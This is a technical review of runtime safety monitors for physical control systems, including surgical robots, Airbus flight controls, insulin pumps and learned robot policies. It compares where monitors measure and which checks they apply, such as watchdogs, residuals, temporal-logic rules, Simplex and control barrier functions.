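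A model that predicted the pH from the commands revealed the mismatch, but only with the cumulative test, because no single residual was large enough to exceed a limit on individual readings. A separate current sensor on the pump's motor could have revealed the fault sooner, because the motor would have kept drawing current after the off command. An actuator monitor that relies on the actuator's own report does not have this advantage.

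Comparing commands with the actuator's response detects an actuator that fails to follow its command, but not one that accurately follows a wrong command. In simulated attacks on the surgical robot's commands, Zhang and colleagues compared each joint's target position with its actual one. The comparison detected false motor torques once the instrument's tip was 0.53 mm off course. It did not detect false target positions until the error reached 2.85 mm, well beyond the 1 mm that the researchers treat as clinically acceptable, because the inner loop moved the arm to the false target. The comparison reveals less when the inner loop follows its target more accurately.

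A command can also be reasonable in itself but rest on false sensor data. In another of Urbina and colleagues' tests, a tank held 0.5 m of water but its sensor falsely reported 0.1 m, so the controller switched on a pump to fill it. A sudden false drop was easy to detect, because a tank cannot drain instantly. When the false reading drifted slowly from the true level, a limit on single residuals missed it and the tank overflowed, but the cumulative test detected it. A drift slow enough to escape the cumulative test as well could not make the tank overflow. A monitor may therefore be good enough if the faults it misses are too small to do harm.

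Ordinary wear can make a reading inaccurate just as slowly. Over six hours under load, one joint of the surgical robot drifted 0.8 degrees from its reported position. Zhang and colleagues' fast detector examined quarter-second windows, and the average drift in each was less than 0.00001 degrees, far too little for it to detect. Detecting the drift required a separate hourly test and an external position sensor.

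False sensor data led to the accident on Qantas flight 72 in October 2008, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three flight data units began to send false values. Some put the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, at over 50 degrees, when it was really about 2. A wing loses lift at too high an angle, so the flight control computers are designed to respond by pushing the nose down. They moved the elevators to 10 degrees nose-down within about a second, and the aircraft pitched down hard enough to lift anyone without a seat belt out of their seat.

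The A330's flight control computers have paired command and monitoring channels like the A320's. They compare the orders that the two channels compute and also check the measured position of the actuator or control surface. According to the ATSB, the position check needs a much shorter confirmation time. These comparisons can detect a miscalculation or a surface that does not move as ordered, but they cannot detect that a correctly computed order is based on false data.

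A separate comparison of the three data units performed that task, but it had a flaw. When a reading strayed too far from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then used the current readings once without repeating the comparison, so another spike at that moment could get through. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011). A learned controller would raise the same difficulty if its monitor used the same sensor readings, because a false reading could lead the controller to issue a dangerous command and the monitor to accept it.

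### Matching the measuring point to the fault

Urbina and colleagues analysed what a monitor can detect if it reads both the commands and the sensor signals. If any two of the controller, the sensors and the actuators are trustworthy, the monitor can detect an attack on the third. Trustworthy sensors alone are enough to detect nearly every attack. If only the controller or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack on the rest can go completely undetected. Random faults should be easier to detect than attacks, since they are not coordinated to hide each other. If a designer can fund only one improvement, the analysis supports giving the monitor its own sensor.

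The monitor also has to read the real signals. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges, made an industrial controller send harmful speed commands to the motor drives while reporting normal operation to the control room. A monitor on the control room's network would have read the false reports. It would have had to sit on the line between the controller and the drives to read what the drives received.

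The table below compares three monitors. The command monitor checks commands against their normal range and spread, without considering the state of the plant. The actuator monitor checks the actuator's response, such as motor current, against both the command and normal limits. The effect monitor checks the plant against safe limits, using its own sensors unless otherwise noted. "First" means that a monitor detects the fault before the other two do, though this may still be hours after the fault occurs, as with the insulin catheter.

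| Fault | Command monitor | Actuator monitor | Effect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command far outside the normal range | First | Slightly late | Late |
| Small constant error in every command | Late | Late | Often first |
| Ordinary command that is wrong for the situation | Never | Never | First |
| Actuator that ignores commands, such as a pump that stays on | Never | First | Late |
| Failure beyond the actuator, such as a leaking catheter | Never | Rarely | First |
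| Reasonable command based on a false sensor reading | Never | Never | First |
| The same, when the effect monitor uses the false sensor too | Never | Never | Late or never |

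## What experiments on monitor placement found

Most of these rankings come from reasoning about how faults travel through a control loop. An experiment to test them would apply the same check to the command, the actuator and the effect in turn, keeping the false-alarm rate constant and injecting the same faults each time. Published experiments usually change both the check and where it measures, so a better result may come from a better calculation rather than an earlier reading.

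### Predicting what a command will do

The RAVEN II is a research robot for remote-controlled surgery. Every millisecond, its control software checks new motor commands against fixed limits before sending them. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared that check with one that predicts the movement a command will cause.

Their check models only the three joints that position the instrument. Leaving out the other four, which mainly turn it, keeps the calculation short. One prediction takes 0.011 milliseconds on average, about 1% of the control cycle. On advice from surgeons, the researchers treated a jump of more than 1 mm within 1 or 2 milliseconds as unsafe. The check raises an alarm if the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all exceed their limits. The researchers set each limit so that only one or two in a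 thousand values from 600 fault-free runs exceeded it.

They then injected faulty operator inputs in 1,925 simulated runs and faulty motor torques in 1,361.

| Faulty signal | Check | Dangerous jumps detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator input | Motion model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Operator input | Built-in limits | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor torque | Motion model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Motor torque | Built-in limits | 81.0% | 4.6% |

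With faulty torques, the motion model detected 84 jumps that the built-in check missed. The published rates imply that it also raised about 65 more false alarms. With faulty operator inputs, it detected 152 jumps that the built-in check missed, but it missed 13 that the built-in check detected and raised about 70 more false alarms. Stricter fixed limits might have detected some of the same jumps with the same increase in false alarms, but the study tested each check at a single setting.

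The built-in check reads the command inside the control software and compares it with a fixed number, while the motion model reads the command after that point and takes the arm's state into account. If a fault arises between the two, the built-in check never reads the faulty command and can respond only when the disturbed arm leads to an abnormal command later.

A faulty operator input enters the loop before either check, so both checks could read the resulting command. Detection still differed by 36 percentage points, and most of that difference must come from the content of the check rather than from reading later. For the torques, the difference was 19 points, and the experiment cannot show how much of it came from reading later.

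Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend placing the check as low in the control chain as possible, just before the robot carries out the command. In the RAVEN II, the last computing component before the motor controllers is an 8-bit microcontroller, which may be too weak to run the motion model. They suggest using a dedicated hardware module instead, but their results come from software.

### Comparing two points in the chain

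Reading the command gives a monitor extra time only while the joint is still responding to that command. On the RAVEN II, which Zhang and colleagues also used in their 2026 study, most of that response takes 9 to 26 milliseconds, so a monitor can detect a sudden fault earlier by roughly that much at most. That is enough time for an automatic cut-off to be useful, but much less than a surgeon needs to react.

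The same lag complicates any monitor that compares a command with its result. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each joint's reported position from its target at 132 samples a second, the difference did not behave like a tracking error, because the samples are 7.6 milliseconds apart and two of the three joints trail their targets by only about 6 milliseconds. At 660 samples a second, they could measure the lag and align the two signals, which cut the spread of the difference by 55% to 70%. A monitor that samples too slowly to do this has to tolerate the lag as noise, which can mask small faults.

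They also predicted each joint's movement from its motor torque and compared the prediction with the reported movement. This check detects a false position report once the error reaches 0.81 mm at the instrument's tip, while the comparison with the target detects it only at 1.35 mm. But the torque check cannot detect a false target, because the arm still moves as predicted from its torque. It probably cannot detect a false torque either, if the log records the torque that the motor actually received.

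With the researchers' clinical limit of 1 mm, the target comparison detects false torques in time and the torque comparison detects false position reports, but neither detects a false target soon enough.

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) describes a similar split between two detectors in a conventional control loop. The detector beside the controller compares the measurements with what the commands should have produced, and responds to faults in the plant. The detector beside the plant estimates what the controller should have sent and compares that with the commands that arrive. It misses plant faults but detects tampering that keeps commands and measurements consistent. With a learned controller, the detector beside the plant would need a copy or an approximation of the network, which brings back the problem of verifying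 it.

The length of the period a monitor checks also matters. Zhang and colleagues calculate that their fast detector, which caught sudden jumps, cannot detect a reported position that drifts by less than 0.77 degrees a second, however large the error becomes. The drift it missed, 0.8 degrees over six hours, was about 20,000 times slower than that limit.

The hourly test that did detect slow errors uses two other motors, which share a cable path with the joint. As the cable stretches under load, the difference between those motors' positions changes in proportion to the joint's error. If the error grows but the difference does not change, the likely cause is a false reading rather than wear. The test would have missed a fault that altered both signals in that proportion.

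The researchers added the errors to existing recordings, so they had to calculate how the arm would have moved in response to false commands. A replayed recording also cannot reproduce how an autonomous controller would react to a false position report by issuing new commands, which would turn an error in the data into real movement.

### Catching oscillations in an airliner's control surfaces

Airbus has a commercial reason to detect unwanted oscillations of control surfaces early, because early detection lets it build lighter aircraft, as Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016) explain in *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*. A servo loop moves each control surface, such as an elevator or rudder, to its commanded angle. A faulty electrical component or a broken mechanical part can introduce an oscillation into this loop, which makes the surface swing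 back and forth and puts load on the structure around it.

An airframe already has to withstand manoeuvres, gusts and turbulence, so it may be able to carry the load from a small oscillation but not from a larger one. If the monitor cannot detect an oscillation of a given size, the structural engineers have to include its load in their calculations and may have to reinforce the airframe. Reliable early detection lets them leave out that reinforcement.

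Els (2019), in *Detection of Oscillatory Actuator Failures in Passenger Airliners*, gives numerical requirements for a monitor, based on consultation with Airbus. The monitor must detect an oscillation of unknown frequency, between 1 and 10 cycles per second, within three cycles, using only the existing sensors. That allows 3 seconds for the slowest oscillation and 0.3 seconds for the fastest. A typical limit on false alarms is one per 100,000 flight hours. Each control surface has two actuators, one active and one on standby, and a false alarm takes a healthy actuator out of active use.

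The A380's monitor works in four steps:

1. It feeds the command into a model of the hydraulic actuator, which predicts the position of the control surface.
2. It subtracts the predicted position from the measured one.
3. It splits this residual into frequency bands.
4. In each band, it counts how often the residual crosses a positive threshold and then a negative one, alternately.

A sustained oscillation produces two such crossings per cycle, so three cycles give six. A brief modelling error during a sharp manoeuvre may cause only one or two, so counting crossings serves as the confirmation stage. This is also why Airbus states the time limit in cycles rather than seconds.

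The A380's monitor uses only the command and the surface angle, so it can detect an oscillation without the structure having to shake first. An effect monitor on the structure would have to distinguish the oscillation from turbulence and gusts, and the oscillation would already be loading the structure by the time it was detected. But like any comparison of a command with its response, the A380's check cannot detect a wrong command such as the one on Qantas flight 72.

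Airbus improved its monitor without changing the measuring points. The A380's model treats quantities such as hydraulic pressure as constant to save computing time. The A350's monitor estimates some of the model's parameters continuously during flight, and Goupil and colleagues report that it detects smaller oscillations earlier. It is harder to tune because it feeds the measured position back into the model, and a fault can corrupt that measurement.

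Goupil and colleagues also tested a method that needs no actuator model and instead measures how similar the command and the surface position are. The results were promising, but the method performed less well at the lowest frequencies. A slow oscillation moves the whole aircraft, and the flight control law commands the surface to counteract that motion. The command then oscillates too and starts to resemble the faulty position. A learned controller that reacts to disturbances could make faults harder to detect with a similarity check in the same way.

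Els held the measuring points fixed and varied only the calculation. In a simulation of the A380 that included the aircraft's reaction to the fault, he compared the existing crossing counter with four other methods on the same residual. He set each method's threshold to the lowest level that gave no false alarms in fault-free training data, then looked for the smallest oscillation that method could detect in time. Three of the four detected smaller oscillations than the crossing counter, and faster. The best measured the strength of each frequency directly, using shorter stretches of data for higher frequencies.

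### A learned controller's plans and its progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors on learned controllers, whereas engineers wrote Airbus's control laws by hand and a person operated the surgical robot. The paper's system, Sentinel, runs two checks in parallel, one on the controller's planned actions and one on video of the robot.

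The controllers were diffusion policies, networks that are trained on human demonstrations and generate a plan by gradually refining random noise. The same scene can therefore lead to different plans. Each plan covers a series of future actions, but the robot carries out only the first few before the network plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. It may be fine to pass an obstacle on either side, but plans that keep switching between left and right suggest that something is wrong.

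Sentinel's consistency check draws a batch of possible plans each time the network runs. It measures how much the spread of plans has changed from the previous batch, over the period both batches cover, and adds up these changes during the attempt. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that only 5% of successful attempts reach. The total never falls, unlike the one in CUSUM. Because the researchers set the threshold from completed attempts, a failure near the start triggers the alarm only if it builds up more inconsistency than nearly any successful attempt does from beginning to end.

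The progress check sends the video so far, along with a description of the task and the time limit, to a vision-language model, a large model that answers questions about images. The model then judges whether the robot is failing. At the time, one such model took 14 seconds on average to reply.

When two simulated robots failed to close a box because they moved erratically, the consistency check detected 99% of failures and the progress check detected 77%. In tests where the robots mostly moved steadily but did the wrong thing, the consistency check detected only 44% of failures. Together, the two checks detected 93%, but false positives rose by 7%. Overall, the combination detected 18% more failures than either check alone.

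Agia and colleagues also recorded a real robot pushing a chair, in ten successful attempts and ten failed ones.

| Check | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Progress on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The consistency check was three seconds faster on average, but this is little evidence about the effect of the measuring point. Timing began at the start of the attempt rather than the start of the failure, so these times are not detection delays. The averages also cover different sets of failures, since each check missed some. An alarm after nearly ten seconds is useful for rescuing a task but would rarely stop a fast arm from hitting someone.

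The consistency check is not an independent hardware monitor either. It needs a batch of sampled plans from the controller itself, and most of these never become commands, so a device wired to the motor drive would not receive them. If the controller's computer hung, the check would lose its input when it was needed. The progress check could run on a separate computer with its own camera, though Agia and colleagues did not set out to test that.

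Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the same experiments and argues that a hierarchy of specialised detectors allows earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector. The evidence is stronger for reliability than for speed, since the combination was only 0.2 seconds faster than the consistency check with the chair. Agia also acknowledges that some failures may involve neither erratic movement nor lack of progress. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms in conditions like those of the calibration runs, but does not ensure that the monitor will detect a failure.

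### Several monitors on the same attempts

Newer studies run many monitors on the same recorded attempts, so each monitor faces the same failures. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing placement. It uses recordings of 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures, by π0.5, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. It compares monitors that read the camera images, the model's internal signals or its planned actions.

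The camera images are inputs to the network, but they also show the effects of its earlier commands, so comparing the image monitors with the action monitors is close to comparing effects with commands. The scores in the table give the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the last column, the researchers trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others.

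| Monitor reads | What it checks | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | How unusual the image is, method 1 | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Camera images | How unusual the image is, method 2 | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Internal signals | Resemblance to known failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Internal signals | How unusual the signals are | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Planned actions | How widely the possible plans vary | 0.793 | 0.843 |
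| Planned actions | Sentinel's consistency check | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The choice of calculation mattered more than the choice of measuring point. On familiar tasks, the best scores at the three measuring points were within 0.14 of each other, while the two checks on planned actions differed by 0.32. The ranking also changed on new tasks. Checks for unusual images or signals did much worse, probably because a new task looks unusual even when it is going well, but the variation in plans remained informative. The best monitor in both columns had an advantage over the others because its designers trained it on 300 failed attempts as well as 300 successful ones.

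Speed also had no simple relationship to the measuring point. The two image checks took 0.25 and 7.3 milliseconds per reading. Sentinel's progress check was slow because it consulted a large model, not because it used a camera.

Sentinel's consistency check had worked well on diffusion policies, but it did no better than chance in the tests reported in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each controller and task. The check's performance depended heavily on the controller and the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for X-VLA on a task with cups but 0.18 on a task with a drawer. Successful robots also change their plans sometimes, and a check that adds up every change may wrongly flag them as failing.

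Seligmann and colleagues built a simpler consistency check that compares each new plan with the unused part of the last one. It needs no extra samples, and it averages over successive plans so that a single change of plan does not trigger it. It scored 0.97 on the same cup task and 0.83 on the same drawer task. A separate device could run this check more easily than the other consistency checks described here, provided that the controller sent the device its whole plan and not just the next command.

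One study paired a plan check with a check on the network's internal signals, which responds to unfamiliar situations even when the actions look smooth. With π0.5 on a task with blocks, the plan check scored 0.95 and the internal check 0.73. With X-VLA on a drawer task, the internal check scored 0.90 and the plan check 0.83. The internal check can respond sooner because it does not need averaging, but it has to read signals from inside the controller's computer.

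*FailureSpot* (2026) gives the usual argument for reading actions or internal signals, that both exist before the robot moves and so allow an early alarm. This argument does not show how early the alarm will come. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) provides a rare comparison with a person watching the robot. On a real task with a stove, a monitor of internal signals detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. On a task with cups, it detected 8 of 14 failures. It missed all four attempts that failed on the first cup, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned. With so few attempts, the true detection rates could be quite different.

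As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only the measuring point on a learned controller. The monitors in studies of learned robots read images, internal signals or planned actions. None reads the current or switching signals at the motor, the place that matters most for a hardware monitor. *RoboMonitor* (2026) comes closest to independence, since it needs only cameras and the written instruction and has no access to the controller, but it is an effect monitor.

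The methods for a better experiment already exist. *ReAP* (2026) combines a camera-based detector with a predictor that scores each planned series of actions before the robot carries it out. In tests on three real tasks, the monitor recorded alarms without stopping the robot, and the researchers then ran competing monitors on the same recordings. An experimenter could also record motor currents and joint positions, and apply one check at each point, keeping the false-alarm rate the same throughout. Gao and colleagues argue that evaluations should report how much warning a monitor gives as well as how accurate it is. Measuring the warning time requires knowing when each failure began, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had to mark by hand.

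## Writing the checks

A check is the rule a monitor uses to pass or block a command. The simplest checks need only a clock, while the most complex need a model of the plant, an estimate of its surroundings and sometimes input from the controller. More complex checks catch faults that simpler ones miss, but they usually take longer to compute and depend on more parts that can fail.

### Watchdog timers

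A watchdog timer checks that the controller is still running. Each heartbeat pulse from the controller restarts a countdown, and the watchdog cuts off the actuator if the countdown reaches zero. If the network runs 50 times a second, a 50-millisecond countdown expires after two missed pulses. The device needs one wire and a counter, and its designer needs to know very little about the plant.

A watchdog misses every wrong command that arrives on time, and wrong commands can be far more common than missing ones. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in an accelerator, a chip that speeds up a neural network's arithmetic. They designed it for satellites, where radiation can flip bits. They ran 100,000 simulations for each of two kinds of network layer, and every simulation flipped one stored bit or disturbed one logic signal for a single clock cycle. On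 the unprotected chip, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults put a wrong result into memory, while most of the others had no effect.

The researchers then flipped 100,000 bits in just the circuit that sequences the chip's calculations. Most of the faults that had any effect produced wrong results rather than freezing the chip. The flipped bit typically made the chip skip part of its work, for example by corrupting a counter so that a loop ended early. The chip still finished, so a heartbeat sent at the end of each calculation would have continued.

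A protected version of the chip runs each calculation twice and compares the results, keeps three copies of the sequencing circuit, and adds error-correcting codes to its data. These measures removed about 96% of the failures, but each layer took 70% to 90% longer to run. Fewer than 1% of the remaining failures were hangs, or one or two for every 100,000 faults. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest a watchdog for these hangs.

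Some watchdogs also trip when a pulse comes too early, which could catch some cases of skipped work. No watchdog can detect a wrong output from a network that is running as trained.

### Range and rate limits

The next simplest checks read the command itself. A range limit and a rate limit do the same job as the software limit in the robot arm's controller, but in a separate device:

minimum ≤ command ≤ maximum

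size of (command − previous command) ≤ largest permitted change

Both checks need only the command and one stored value, and a small logic chip can evaluate them in under a microsecond. The limits can come from the machine's ratings or from records of normal operation.

When a command exceeds its range, the monitor can trip or clamp the command to the nearest permitted value. Clamping keeps the machine running, but if the controller is stuck commanding a huge torque, the machine receives the largest permitted torque for as long as the fault lasts. A monitor that clamps should therefore count how often it does so, and trip if the clamping persists.

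When a monitor reads a network's output more often than the network updates it, the rate limit has to apply to the change between network outputs, not between readings. If the network runs 50 times a second and the monitor reads its output 1,000 times a second, the monitor reads the same value twenty times and then a jump. The limit also has to allow fast changes in emergencies. Suppose an elbow motor can produce 60 newton-metres in either direction and the limit is 500 newton-metres per second. A sudden stop may require going from full torque one way to full torque the other way, which takes at least 0.24 seconds under this limit. Yet the same limit still lets a faulty controller go from zero to full torque in 0.12 seconds.

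Neither limit catches a harmful command of ordinary size. An artificial pancreas, for example, reads a patient's blood sugar from a sensor and sets the rate of an insulin pump. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) injected faults into OpenAPS, a controller that already limits its maximum dose, and kept every altered value within its permitted range. About 34% of the simulated runs still became hazardous, although in 7% of those the hazard began before the fault did.

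### Residuals against an actuator model

A limit on the command does not reveal whether the actuator obeyed. For that, the monitor has to compare the measured response with a predicted one, as the A380's monitor does. Many actuators close a roughly fixed fraction of the gap to their command in each time step, which gives a simple model:

new prediction = old prediction + fraction × (command − old prediction)

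residual = measured response − prediction

Suppose a motor's current closes 39% of its remaining gap to the command every millisecond, and the command jumps from 0 to 10 amps. Two milliseconds later, a healthy motor draws 6.3 amps. Comparing that current directly with the command would suggest an error of 3.7 amps, even though the motor is responding normally. The residual is zero because it compares the current with the expected 6.3 amps. If a broken connection keeps the current at zero, the residual is 6.3 amps in size.

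The threshold has to allow for errors in the model. Another healthy motor might close only 33% of the gap per millisecond and so draw 5.5 amps at the same moment. A threshold below 0.8 amps would trip on that motor every time the command jumped by this much. Adding up residuals over time, as in the cumulative test that Urbina and colleagues used, can catch smaller faults if they last.

Checking each reading takes a few additions and multiplications. Getting a trustworthy measurement of the response is harder. A motor drive usually has its own current sensor and adjusts the current until the reading matches the command. If that sensor reads 20% low, the motor draws 25% too much current. A monitor that uses the same sensor will calculate a residual near zero, because the faulty reading matches the command. Even with its own sensor, the monitor will not detect a wrong command if the motor follows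 it correctly.

### Rules that depend on the situation

Catching an ordinary command at the wrong moment requires a rule that ties the command to the state of the plant. Hazard analysis already describes unsafe control actions in this way. Zhou and colleagues turn those descriptions into something a device can check by writing them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured values behave over time. Each rule has the form

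G((condition 1 ∧ condition 2 ∧ …) ⇒ ¬command)

G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment while the system runs. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Most conditions compare a measurement, or its rate of change, with a threshold. The whole line means that whenever all the conditions hold, the controller must not issue that command.

Engineers can derive the rules in four steps:

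1. List the accidents and hazards that matter.
2. Choose the measured quantities that bear on them, including rates of change, and divide each into ranges.
3. Pair every combination of ranges with every command.
4. Keep the pairs that could lead to a hazard.

For the artificial pancreas, the hazards are too much insulin and too little. The quantities are blood sugar, insulin on board (insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used) and the rates at which both are changing. The controller can raise, lower, stop or maintain the insulin rate. The analysis produced twelve rules, one of which is

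G((sugar above target ∧ sugar rising ∧ insulin on board falling ∧ insulin on board < β) ⇒ ¬lower insulin)

Clinicians can supply the structure of this rule, but the right threshold β differs from patient to patient. Zhou and colleagues fitted β to simulated runs with injected faults, setting each threshold as close as possible to the values recorded in hazardous runs while still covering all of them. A looser threshold would trip more often in harmless situations.

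The monitor did worse when its thresholds were fitted only to fault-free data, raising no alarm for the hazard in 9% of simulations. It also did badly when thresholds fitted to a group of patients were applied to others. In three patients for whom the researchers reported both versions, the monitor missed at most 2% of hazards with personal thresholds, compared with 21% to 28% with group thresholds.

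The researchers tested the rules on 20 simulated patient profiles with two different controllers, in runs of about 12 hours. For comparison, they also tested a monitor based on general medical guidelines, such as keeping blood sugar between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Another monitor used a model of the patient, as in predictive control, to calculate the blood sugar that would follow each command. Others were classifiers trained on the same simulations. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system stopped insulin delivery or set it to the maximum, depending on the predicted hazard.

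| Monitor | Hazards averted | New hazards caused | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context rules | 54.0% | 8 | 0.25 ms |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 | 1.3 ms |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 | 31 ms |
| Predictive control | 4.3% | 123 | 124 ms |

The context rules gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the guideline and predictive-control monitors. The trained classifiers gave about 40 minutes more warning than the rules but raised far more false alarms, and the unnecessary corrections created new hazards. The rules' greater selectivity was therefore more valuable than the classifiers' earlier warning. Even two hours was often not enough, partly because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

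The poor result for predictive control is probably due more to the monitor's short horizon than to prediction in general. The monitor calculated blood sugar only one step (five minutes) ahead, while hazards took about three hours on average to develop. A longer forecast might have done much better.

The simulated patients also ate nothing during the runs. Meals caused most of the false alarms when Howsmon and colleagues looked for failed catheters, so the rules would probably raise more false alarms in daily life than in these tests, where they raised them in 10% to 12% of the runs without a hazard. The monitor uses the controller's own glucose readings, so the study had to assume that those readings were sound or that some other mechanism protected them.

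Rules written by hand can also be strict enough to be safe but leave the machine unable to work. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes a tool that looks for rules that are safe and still let the machine work. The tool identifies alert states, which the machine has to pass through before it can violate a safety condition, and tries out interventions for each one. A program then explores every possible sequence of states to confirm that the violation cannot happen and that the machine can still do its job. A mobile robot, for example, must always be able to reach a state in which it is moving. When the tool finds no solution, this second requirement is often the cause. The laboratory has applied the method to a factory robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

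### Checking that recovery is still possible

A look-ahead check calculates where a command would take the plant, so nobody has to list the dangerous combinations in advance. The motion model on the RAVEN II surgical robot is a very short look-ahead. But a safe next state is not enough for a machine with momentum, as in the example of the car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour.

The Simplex architecture accounts for momentum by accepting a command only if the backup controller could still keep the plant safe from the resulting state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) defines a recoverable command more generally, as one that leads, whatever disturbance occurs, to a state from which some sequence of commands keeps the plant safe indefinitely.

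A cart rolling towards a wall makes the calculation concrete. Suppose it can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², the monitor checks a new command every 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The cart can still stop if

speed² ÷ (2 × braking) ≤ distance to the wall

At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 m to stop, so it is still safe 1.1 m from the wall. The monitor calculates the speed and distance that each command would produce and applies the test to them.

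| Command for the next 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.2 m/s | 0.89 m | 1.21 m | Reject |
| Hold speed | 2.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.00 m | Reject |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.8 m/s | 0.91 m | 0.81 m | Accept |

A check that tested only whether the cart would hit the wall in the next 0.1 seconds would let it coast at 2 m/s until it was 0.2 m away. Even with full braking from there, the cart would hit the wall at 1.8 m/s.

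The test works only if the cart can brake at least as hard as the test assumes. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s², the cart in the table needs 1.33 m to stop, and it hits the wall at 0.8 m/s even though the monitor rejected every command it should have. The designer therefore has to use the weakest braking the cart might have and add the distance it travels before the brakes respond. At 2 m/s, that is 4 cm for every 20 milliseconds of signalling and cut-off.

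The cart's stopping distance has a formula, but few machines are that simple. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that use a safe region computed in advance from monitors that simulate the backup controller as they run. A precomputed region is quick to check, but impractical to calculate for machines with many joints or complicated motion. Simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings, but it takes more computing time during operation, and errors in the model can grow the further ahead it simulates.

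The F-16's ground collision avoidance system simulates an automatic pull-up and compares the predicted path with a terrain map, adding a margin for error. To decide how late the pull-up could start, engineers had test pilots dive towards the ground and trigger the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers concluded from these flights that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A monitor for a learned controller needs a similar figure even when there is no pilot, because every early intervention interrupts useful work.

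Simulation also removes the need to prove the backup controller correct in advance. In the version by Mehmood and colleagues, an unverified backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's choice and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The monitor simulates the sequence and stores it if it is safe. If a later proposal fails the test, or the simulation takes too long, the machine follows the stored sequence. Neither controller's mistakes can therefore cause an accident, provided that the monitor is correct, its model covers the real plant and the machine starts with a safe sequence. In one simulation, 15 F-16s flown by neural networks had to cross a circle at once. Two collided without the monitor, and with it all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

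### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then intervenes completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the plant can still stay safe and zero at the limit. The monitor then requires every command to satisfy

rate of change of h + γ × h ≥ 0

The safety margin h may shrink no faster than γ × h, where γ is a constant. As the margin approaches zero, so does the permitted rate, and h never becomes negative. Hobbs and colleagues give a more general form in which any steadily increasing function of h that equals zero when h is zero can replace γ × h.

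For the cart, a suitable margin comes from rearranging the stopping formula:

h = 2 × braking × distance − speed²

With braking of 2 m/s², h is 4 × distance − speed². Distance falls at a rate equal to the speed, and speed changes at the commanded acceleration, so

rate of change of h = −4 × speed − 2 × speed × acceleration

Putting this into the inequality and solving for the command gives an upper limit on it:

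acceleration ≤ γ × h ÷ (2 × speed) − 2

The table shows this limit at 2 m/s, with γ set to 1 per second, and compares it with the Simplex test. Negative acceleration means braking.

| Distance to the wall | h | Most the barrier allows | Most the Simplex test allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 8 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 2 | −1.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

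When the cart is 3 m from the wall, the barrier stops it from speeding up, and after that makes it brake progressively harder. A larger γ delays this, so with γ at 4 the cart could still hold its speed 1.5 m from the wall. The monitor replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. For a single motor this means taking the smaller of two numbers, but with several motors the monitor has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

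Choosing h is the difficult part. The distance to the wall does not work on its own, because its rate of change depends only on the present speed, so the inequality would contain no acceleration for the monitor to limit. Even an h that includes speed fails if the actuators are sometimes too weak to satisfy the inequality. For a robot arm or an aircraft, finding a function that works in every state without forbidding too much can be a research project.

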